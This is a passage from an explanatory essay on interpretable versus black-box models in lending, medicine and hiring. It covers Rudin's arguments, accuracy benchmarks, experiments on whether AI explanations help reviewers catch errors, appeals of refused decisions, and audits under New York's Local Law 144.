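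An imitation can also match a model's predictions while relying on different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple formula that imitated its scores and depended partly on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

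This argument works best against methods such as LIME, which fit a simpler model to imitate the black box. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the decision, can be exactly true of the black box. Rudin objects that the bank doesn't know which change would be easiest for the applicant, so it may tell her to find a better-paid job when she would rather have saved more. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using a model whose calculation people can read directly, so that the calculation serves as the explanation.

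### How to read a simple model

Suppose the bank uses this scorecard and lends to anyone whose points add up to at least 200:

| | Fewest points | Middle | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | Under £25,000: 10 | £25,000 to £44,999: 40 | £45,000 or more: 90 |
| Monthly debt payments | Over £600: 50 | £301 to £600: 75 | £300 or less: 100 |
| Late payments in two years | Two or more: 20 | One: 60 | None: 80 |

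The woman who earns £30,000 pays £700 a month towards her debts and has made one late payment. She gets 40 + 50 + 60 = 150 points, so the bank refuses her. She can see that either an income of £45,000 or debt payments of £300 a month would have brought her to exactly 200, but that a clean payment record alone would not have been enough. She can also ask why earning £45,000 instead of £44,999 adds 50 points.

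As with SHAP, the main reason depends on what she is compared with. She lost 50 points each on income and debts relative to the maximum, but she fell further short on income than on debts relative to the barely approved applicants in the earlier example. Anyone can still do both calculations, and neither involves an estimate.

A person reads a decision tree by starting at the first question and following the answers to a decision. Rudin gives an even simpler model, a list of three rules that the program CORELS produced from Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more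 than half of the forms with that many factors will contain a mistake.

A generalised additive model also adds up points, but it reads them off curves:

score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debts) + f₃(late payments)

Here b is a starting value and each f is a curve fitted to the data, so the model consists of one number and three graphs. To score an applicant, the reader finds her income on the first graph, her debts on the second and her late payments on the third, then adds the heights of the curves at those points to b. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes a leading model of this kind, the explainable boosting machine from Microsoft Research.

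The drawback of this simplicity is that the income curve stays the same whatever the applicant owes. The bank's model in the SHAP example took off an extra 15 points for the combination of low income and high debts, which a purely additive model cannot do. Developers can add a graph for the combined effect of two particular inputs, but each added graph gives the reader more to take in.

### Why a simple model might be just as accurate

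Rudin expects good simple models to exist because data rarely single out one best model. A bank has records of a limited number of past borrowers, for example, and many different formulas may fit those records almost equally well. Rudin uses the term "Rashomon set" for the models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. This is a hypothesis about what usually happens, so a particular dataset may not have a simple model that is accurate enough.

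Someone still has to find the simple model. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy the developer would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Searches like this can be extremely slow, though CORELS took under a minute on the Florida data.

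Because there are so many of these models, retraining can also produce a different one. Rudin sees this instability as an advantage because the bank's experts can choose the version that makes most sense to them. But it is a problem for an applicant near the cut-off, who might pass under one version and fail under another.

### How large the gap is on tables of data

Several comparisons found that simpler models lost almost no accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested models that predict heart disease from survey answers. An explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, a black-box method that combines many decision trees. The explainable model made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while a newer black-box model took 19 minutes to reach 0.8440. Kruschel, Hambauer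 and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team won a prize with an additive model, and she reports that readable models did as well as black boxes on that data.

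Other comparisons did find that simpler models were less accurate. Many of them report AUC, which for loans is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model. It recommends keeping the black box and explaining it, because predictions rebuilt from the explanations were nearly as good as the black box's own. Rudin could reply that an explanation can reproduce most predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them.

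The broadest evidence comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which ranks methods on 51 datasets using chess-style ratings. After tuning, CatBoost rated 1475 and the explainable boosting machine, an additive model, rated 1236. That difference implies CatBoost would do better on about 80% of datasets. The best method on each dataset had on average 15.0% less error than the additive model and 7.8% less than CatBoost. But the additive model rated about the same as XGBoost, another popular black box, at its default settings, so an organisation that doesn't tune its black box carefully may gain no accuracy from it.

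For loans, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets but did not include an additive model. The main readable method was logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight. On six large datasets in which 15% of borrowers defaulted, it reached an AUC of 0.716, against 0.770 for CatBoost and 0.783 for TabPFN-3, a model pretrained on many other tables. This means logistic regression ranked a defaulter as riskier than a repayer about 72 times in 100, and TabPFN-3 did so about 78 times.

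That gap is large, but it depends on how much data the lender has. When trained on only 750 past borrowers, logistic regression reached 0.673 and CatBoost 0.677. Logistic regression's errors in predicting the overall default rate also averaged out to almost zero, whereas TabPFN-3 underestimated the rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. A bank that noticed this underestimate could correct it with a separate adjustment.

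A bank can't tell in advance how much accuracy it would lose by using a simpler model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone will default. The characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would suit it. A bank that has tried one scorecard and found it less accurate therefore hasn't shown that it needs a black-box model.

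Rudin proposes two rules to make organisations look harder for readable models. The stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well readable models performed, which a regulator would need to know anyway when deciding whether to waive an explainability requirement.

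She also thinks benchmarks underrate readable models because they hold the data fixed. When she helped predict electrical failures under New York's streets, the methods differed by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those mistakes improved the predictions significantly. This is one researcher's account of her own project.

### Images and text

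All of these comparisons use tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as income or age. A single pixel of a mammogram means nothing on its own, so a scorecard for pixels would be useless. Neural networks do well on images because they construct their own features from the pixels, but people can't read those features.

Rudin thinks interpretable models are possible for images too. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photo with parts of earlier photos, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey she later wrote with colleagues, claims that interpretable models can solve even the hardest image benchmarks.

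However, only the last step of the bird network is readable. A neural network still calculates how similar two patches are, and nobody can follow that calculation. With this design, a radiologist can see which earlier tumour a suspicious area resembles, which Transpara's marks don't show, but can't follow the whole calculation as they could with a scorecard.

No readable model, such as a scorecard or short decision tree, comes close to a large language model at interpreting a claimant's letter or summarising a medical file. A benefits agency could limit the opaque step by using a language model only to extract facts from the letter, then applying a readable rule to those facts. An official could check the facts against the letter. This works for dates and amounts, but not when interpreting the letter requires judgement, such as deciding whether the pain someone describes amounts to a disability.

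### When complex models serve a regulator better

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to evaluate whether explanation tools could help lenders manage complex models as the law requires. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) tested the fidelity and consistency of the information produced by seven companies' tools and several open-source ones. With Scott Nelson, Blattner and Spiess also studied whether a regulator should restrict lenders to simple models.

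*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) imagines a lender who wants accurate predictions and a regulator who also has another goal, such as a smaller gap in approvals between ethnic groups. The regulator cannot take in a complex model, so she sees only a summary, a short formula that approximates the model's scores from a few inputs. She could allow only simple models, which she can see completely, or allow any model whose summary has the weights she wants.

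The analysis assumes that the lender minimises the average squared error of its predictions, that the summary is a linear formula, and that the regulator knows as much about the borrowers' data as the lender does. Let f(x) be the prediction the lender would like to make for an applicant with data x, and g(x) the one the regulator would like. If they disagree about the right predictions, allowing complex models is better for the regulator exactly when

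min E[(f(x) − g(x) − s(x))²] < min E[(g(x) − t(x))²]

where E is the average over applicants, and s and t are the best short formulas for their tasks. The left side measures how badly a short formula captures the disagreement between lender and regulator. The right side measures how badly one captures the regulator's ideal predictions. Complex models therefore win when the disagreement is easier to summarise than the predictions are. Simple models win when the disagreement is large and hard to pin down, or when a short formula already predicts nearly as well as a complex one.

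Blattner and colleagues tested this using data on about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 pieces of information about each. The complex model used all 518, and the simple one was a linear formula with five. A "general" explanation summarised the complex model using the five inputs most useful for predicting repayment. A "targeted" explanation used the five most useful for predicting whether someone belonged to an ethnic minority. The lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying.

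| | Approval gap between majority and minority (percentage points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.114 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | about 0 | 0.103 |

The complex model with a targeted explanation was fairer by this measure and more accurate than either simple model. Because the regulator chooses what the explanation covers, the lender can't pick a flattering one. Bordt and colleagues worried about that kind of selection when explanations are used in disputes.

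This is good evidence against restricting lenders to very simple formulas, but weaker evidence against Rudin's argument. A formula that ignores 513 of 518 inputs is a weak comparison, and an additive model might have performed much better. The regulator must also know which kind of unfairness to look for, since an explanation aimed at ethnic gaps could miss unfairness to disabled people. The explanation goes only to her, so a refused applicant learns nothing from it.

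### What a small loss means in people

One percentage point of accuracy equals 1,000 decisions in every 100,000. A difference in AUC doesn't translate directly into a number of mistakes, because that number depends on where the bank sets its cut-off. But Blattner and colleagues also report each model's approval rates in a second test, on economic downturns. In normal conditions, the unrestricted complex model approved 53.4% of the people who would default and 89.7% of those who would repay. The lender's simple model approved 63.2% and 88.2%, respectively.

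Suppose that 15,000 of 100,000 applicants would default. Rounded to the nearest ten, the mistakes are:

| | Complex model | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to people who default | 8,010 | 9,470 |
| Refusals of people who would repay | 8,760 | 10,000 |
| All wrong decisions | 16,770 | 19,470 |

The simple model is 2.7 percentage points less accurate, so it makes 2,700 more mistakes, including 1,240 refusals of people who would have repaid. These figures are only illustrative, because the 15,000 is assumed and the test relied on assumptions about how some previously rejected applicants would have behaved.

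The readable model could still leave fewer people wrongly refused if it made mistakes easier to correct. The bank would have to reverse about one in eight of the 10,000 wrongful refusals, on top of any it would have reversed with the complex model. If the accuracy gap were a tenth as large, reversing about one in 70 would be enough.

### Readable models can be unjust or too long

Being able to read a model doesn't make it fair. Rudin mentions a scoring system from 1928 that rated people as more likely to violate parole if they were a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Her own three-rule list predicts from age and sex alone that a 19-year-old man will be arrested, even if he has no criminal record. Anyone can see these rules and object to them, which is an advantage over a black box. But a rule about previous arrests can affect racial groups very differently even though it doesn't mention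 race, and discovering that requires testing the outcomes.

A simpler model only helps if people are allowed to read it. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be fairly easy to understand if its owner published it. The owner has little reason to, since few courts would pay for a formula they could copy. A bank could keep its scorecard secret for the same reason.

Finally, a model stops being readable as it grows. Rudin cites the common estimate that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, and an additive model of the credit-card data could have 518 graphs. She notes that a long model can still yield a short, true reason for an applicant. If a bank refuses anyone who meets any of several hundred conditions, it can tell a refused applicant which one she met, such as having at least four bad debts in the past, but the bank's validator would still have to read them all.

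## Whether explanations help people catch errors and contest decisions

Even a short, accurate explanation is useful only if the reader can act on it. A loan officer reviewing a model's recommendations needs to notice when one is wrong, while a rejected applicant needs to get a wrong decision changed. Researchers have run many experiments on people in the loan officer's position, but the results don't carry over to the applicant, who has no say in whether the bank follows the model.

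### How much an explanation adds to a recommendation

On average, people who get an explanation with an AI recommendation decide only slightly better than people who get the recommendation alone. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories. In the comparison with unexplained recommendations, which covered 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who saw explanations would do better than about 54% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

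The true benefit may be smaller still, because the estimate was 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with the weakest methods but only 0.05 in those with the strongest, which could be due to chance. Feature attribution appeared to help a little and counterfactual explanations not at all, but that difference could also be due to chance. The recommendation itself mattered much more than the explanation. People given both outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations.

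*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among ten clinicians who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Working alone, they were wrong by 23.5 days on average. Their error fell to 15.7 days when they could see a model's estimate, and to 14.3 days when they could also see which earlier images the model had matched to parts of the new one. The last improvement could be due to chance. Some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without them, and neither their experience nor anything else known about them beforehand predicted who would benefit. The model alone was wrong by only 9.4 days, so the clinicians could have improved most by trusting it more. But they had no training in estimating age by eye, and the results might have differed on a task they knew well.

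### More agreement, but not more discernment

Explanations can make people accept good and bad advice alike, which leaves their accuracy unchanged. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw a written explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive tone. The explanations did not measurably change accuracy. People followed the predictions more often when they came with a neutral explanation, and an exploratory analysis suggested that explanations raised agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones.

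A field experiment with experienced reviewers found something similar. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a competition for social innovations. Written reasons made the evaluators more likely to follow the AI's recommendations, especially to reject an entry, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw only the recommendations. An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), found that the reasons raised agreement with the AI by 12 percentage points on subjective criteria and made no difference on objective ones. Reviewers can check for themselves whether an entry meets an objective criterion, so persuasive reasons have less influence on them.

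It is less clear whether AI with written reasons was better than no AI. The 2025 abstract reports that evaluators did better with AI than without it, whether or not the AI gave reasons. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a later version in which only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions. Both versions use an expert panel's opinion of the entries as the measure of quality, and experts can be wrong about unconventional ideas.

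Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could not easily check an AI's answers themselves. High-school graduates judged the AI's answers to eight very hard science and mathematics questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw the answer alone or with one of four kinds of text. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the accuracy rates in the paper.

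| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the usual kinds of explanation persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their data only partly support this. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points and of right answers by 14, so the answers people accepted were right more often than when they saw no explanation. Arguments both for and against the answer look most useful for catching mistakes. But each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence.

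### Earlier experiments on noticing mistakes

Researchers had already seen similar results with older kinds of model. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI roughly as accurate as they were. The AI's recommendations improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

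A readable model doesn't necessarily help either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula. People who saw a short formula were better at anticipating what the model would predict. However, when the model badly mispriced an unusual apartment, people who could see the formula were less able to correct the error. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted them from what was odd about the apartment.

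The experiment's result complicates Rudin's case for readable models, but only for one of their uses. It is evidence about quick, repeated use, such as a loan officer glancing at a formula for each of forty applications. Rudin's team read its models to find faults in the data before anyone relied on the models, which is closer to the work of a validator who has weeks to study a formula.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the model's predictions came with an explanation, an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations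 and 4.4 points with them. Some clinicians were instead shown predictions from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. This lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The highlighted areas had little to do with the diagnosis, so they should have alerted clinicians to the model's bias. Perhaps clinicians didn't look closely, or assumed that the model had detected something they had missed. Even specialists find it hard to overrule a system they believe is good. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers'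 fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The study did not test explanations, but it shows how large an effect they would have to counteract.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

The best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance (following AI advice when it is wrong) comes from Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023). Their 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the five studies showed that people weighed the effort of checking the AI against what they could gain by it. How much they relied on it depended on how hard the maze and the explanation were to follow and how much money was at stake. On this account, many earlier explanations failed because they didn't make checking any easier. Checking whether a suggested route through a large maze hits a wall is much quicker than finding a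 route. Reading a list of feature attributions may take as long as judging the case from scratch, and the reader still has to judge the case afterwards.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested explanations on LSAT questions and on visual puzzles in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. In one study of the puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate, at 48.8%.

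On the LSAT questions, people who saw a language model's explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. The model was right 60% of the time, so people who saw explanations did better than they would have by copying it. They also corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, compared with 27.5% for those without explanations. Someone who reads that an argument confuses correlation with cause can check this against the passage, but a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture.

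Even so, people missed more than half of the AI's mistakes in the condition that worked best. Each group had only 20 people, and the two tasks used different models and styles of explanation, so something other than checkability may explain the contrast. Cohen and colleagues also used expert-written explanations from Bansal's study for the same kind of question. These helped much less than the language model's explanations, though readers could presumably check them too.

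Other evidence also favours explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, mentions one in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI fact-checking, cites research in which explanations and links to sources reduced overreliance, although few people opened the sources. Links might therefore help partly by reminding people that the answer could be wrong, not only by letting them check it.

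The loan officer would find it easier to check an explanation that cites facts from the applicant's file than one that describes the model. If she reads that the applicant pays £700 a month towards debts and has made one late payment, she can compare both facts with the bank statements in a minute. But she can't use the file to check whether debt lowered the score by 22.5 points. So explanations are more likely to help her find a wrong figure than to notice that the model has given a correct figure too much weight.

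### Learning from results

People might also need practice to use explanations well. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever was better alone, according to their abstract on The Living Library. Combining the two helped mainly in tasks where people alone already outperformed the AI, and explanations did not change this overall pattern.

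Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same research and found that only 10 of the 74 papers told participants whether their decisions had been right. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.3 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty around that figure includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

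Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help only if people can use feedback to learn which ones to believe. This is plausible, because someone who sees both the explanation and the outcome in many cases can learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But no experiment in the collection randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, and the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks.

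Many decisions that explanation laws cover provide very little of this feedback. A loan officer, for instance, never finds out whether the people she refused would have repaid.

### Overruling the model for the wrong reason

An explanation can also lead people to reject good advice. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied staff at a large fashion company. According to Brown's summary for MIT Sloan, the staff accepted recommendations more often from a model they could not interpret than from one they could. People who can see how a model works can find something in it to disagree with even when the model is right.

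McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which explanations highlighted either gender or factors relevant to the task. People overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when they saw gender highlighted, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others, and the explanations did not make decisions fairer. A model that uses gender may still be right about a particular person, even though its use of gender seems a good reason to overrule it. The result supports Bordt and colleagues, who would rather test a model's decisions directly.

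### Time per decision

Few of these experiments measured how long people took. In the ultrasound study, clinicians spent 17.2 seconds on each image with the model's estimate alone and 19.6 seconds when they also had an explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, so Nicolson and colleagues report that explanations did not slow participants down, but a study of ten clinicians could easily have missed a real delay. A 14% increase would matter to a clinic that reads hundreds of images a day.

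Marusich and colleagues found that people responded much more slowly after extremely persuasive explanations than in the other conditions. The measured times exclude most of the reading, because the text appeared word by word and timing started only when it was complete. They also cite a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues, in which some ways of making people rely less on wrong AI answers also slowed them down. Some delay is hard to avoid if explanations are meant to get people to check, and a reviewer who takes no longer with explanations may not be reading them.

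### Whose reasons the reviewer gives

Reviewers may also use the machine's arguments when they explain their own decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible methods the agent would argue for. The specialists chose that method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% justified their choices with the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

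Both methods were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. The agent always gave reasons, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of its arguments. Still, the result raises a concern about explanations under Article 86 of the AI Act, which must describe the AI system's role in the decision. A loan officer might sincerely write that she refused a loan because of the applicant's debts, without realising that this reason came from the system.

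### What happens when people contest decisions

All of these experiments tested explanations on people reviewing a case, not on the person whose loan or benefit was at stake. They therefore can't show whether a refused applicant would have understood the explanation or used it to win an appeal.

Martens and colleagues (2025), cited by Marusich and colleagues, turned SHAP results and counterfactuals into short stories for general readers. The readers found the stories more convincing than the original explanations in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. They also understood the model's reasoning much better from the SHAP stories than from the raw numbers, but were no more or less likely to agree with its decisions. This suggests that a bank could explain a refusal in a letter most people would follow, but finding the explanation more convincing doesn't help an applicant contest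 the decision.

American insurers that run private Medicare plans must give specific reasons when they refuse to approve a treatment. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, they refused about 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the other refusals were probably wrong much less often. Still, most refusals were not appealed, even though insurers had to give reasons and appeals had a good chance of success. Because the requirement covered every refusal, the figures can't show whether more or fewer people would have appealed, or won, without reasons.

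For a study published in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people review their credit reports with a trained helper. About a quarter found and disputed a mistake that might have affected their credit score, and roughly four in five of those got something changed. About 5% of all participants moved into a better risk category, which could have earned them a cheaper loan. This supports Vredenburgh's view that people need expert help as well as information. It also supports Huang and Grote's point that someone who suspects a wrong figure needs to see their file, since the participants found the mistakes in their data, not in an explanation of a score.

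Neither study shows whether people contest decisions more successfully when they know the reasons for them, which is the most important question for explanation laws. Stewart's survey of court cases comes closer, but it recorded access to evidence about the system, which is more than a list of reasons. Official records don't show this either. American mortgage lenders report to the government why they refuse applications, but the public data don't record whether applicants contested the refusals. The GDPR doesn't require companies to publish how many people ask for an explanation or how those people use it.

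A lender could test whether fuller explanations help people catch errors without withholding anything the law requires. It could randomly send some refused applicants the standard notice and others a longer letter with the figures it used, the change that would have altered the decision and a person to call. It could compare how many in each group found a mistake, asked for a review and got a different decision. If the longer letter produced more complaints but no more corrections, that would be a strong argument against requiring it. If it produced more corrections, the lender would also learn how many of its refusals were wrong.

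### How often workplaces meet the conditions

Explanations have worked best for reviewers who could check them against information they had at hand. Feedback on earlier decisions probably helps too. Reviewers also need time to use the explanation and the power to overrule the model, although these experiments mostly assumed they had that power.

The studies did not count how many workplaces provide all of this, and the experiments often did not provide all of it either. Berger and colleagues mention another review in which only 6 of 124 studies gave participants feedback. In actual hospitals, heatmaps and similar explanations may not change how doctors diagnose at all, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians.

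The Swedish breast-screening trial met the conditions fairly well. Radiologists could inspect the marked areas, and biopsies later showed whether a suspicion was right, but the radiologists' instructions limited their freedom to overrule the highest scores. A loan officer can check the facts in a file, but her bank may expect her to process too many files to check each one carefully.

Better models could make this worse. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research suggesting that employers have to pay more to keep reviewers attentive as mistakes become rarer, because most checks turn up nothing. An employer may then reasonably accept an occasional failure, even when doing so doesn't make sense for the person who gets the wrong decision.

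Noticing a mistake is also not enough if the organisation has no practical way to fix it, as with the teachers' scores in Houston.

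## Whether documentation and audits hold organisations to account

People who receive an automated decision seldom have the time, money or expertise to find out what went wrong with it, so some scholars would rather leave that to specialists. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the law scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned that a right to an explanation could make people feel in control without giving them much control. They put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, which require organisations to assess risky systems before using them and encourage independent bodies to certify them. American guidance on banks' models is based on a similar idea.

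In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that publishing a program's code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Few people can tell from code how a program will behave, and publishing the code doesn't prove that the organisation used it. They proposed that the organisation put its rule in the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope before making any decisions, so that it can't change the rule unnoticed. With each decision, it would supply a mathematical proof that the sealed rule produced the result. Anyone could verify the proof without seeing the rule.

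Such a proof would have helped the Houston teachers, who had no way to know whether SAS had followed its own method. But it would not have shown whether the method was any good, or whether someone had entered the wrong students' results. Somebody has to examine the records and test the system to find that out.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose an employer uses software to choose which applicants for a sales job get an interview. An audit starts with criteria, for example that the software must not pick women much less often than men. The criteria limit what the audit can find, so an auditor who checks only for differences by sex and race will not discover that the software rejects people with disabilities.

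The auditor then needs access to records of who applied, their sex and what the software recommended, so that she can compare men with women. To find out why the software treats them differently, she may also have to run invented applications through it, or see the past hiring decisions its developers used to train it. After that she runs her tests and writes a report, but she cannot require a remedy. The employer might retrain the software, stop using it or reconsider the people it rejected, or it might file the report and change nothing.

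New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires annual audits of some hiring software. It prescribes a calculation and a public summary but, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), largely leaves auditors to decide how they get access to the software, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. The law does not require a remedy, however bad the audit's result.

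### What a selection ratio measures and misses

The calculation in the New York law is called an impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. Software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The employer just passes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb American regulators have long used, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

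Small changes to the example show how much the ratio can hide:

| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software picks applicants | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| Same, plus 20 rejected women who did not state their sex | 50 of 100 | 40 of 120 | 0.67 |
| Same, plus 20 selected women who did not state their sex | 50 of 100 | 60 of 120 | 1.00 |
| Different software: scores above the median | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
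| Different software: 20 highest scores | 16 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.25 |

The second and third rows use the method by which Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far missing information could move a ratio. If *x* applicants did not state their sex, the women's true selection rate lies between

selected women ÷ (women + *x*) and (selected women + *x*) ÷ (women + *x*)

The last two rows concern software that scores people instead of picking them. Here, the ratio required by law compares the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. An employer that interviews only the 20 best scorers could therefore publish a perfect ratio while interviewing four times as many men as women.

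The ratio also ignores qualifications. If the women who applied had more sales experience than the men, equal selection rates could conceal discrimination against them. If they had less, that difference could explain a low ratio without any discrimination. With only 200 applicants, software that treated men and women identically would still produce a gap like the one in the first row by chance in roughly one audit in six. A low ratio is therefore a reasonable prompt for investigation, but the ratio alone is a poor basis for deciding whether the software discriminates.

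### Few employers published an audit

A few months after the New York law took effect, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the documents that 391 employers should have published if the law applied to them (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students acted as keen job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the software. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

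The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than anything else or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. Two companies can use identical software and only one will need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit means that the employer doesn't use such software, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is hiding a bad result.

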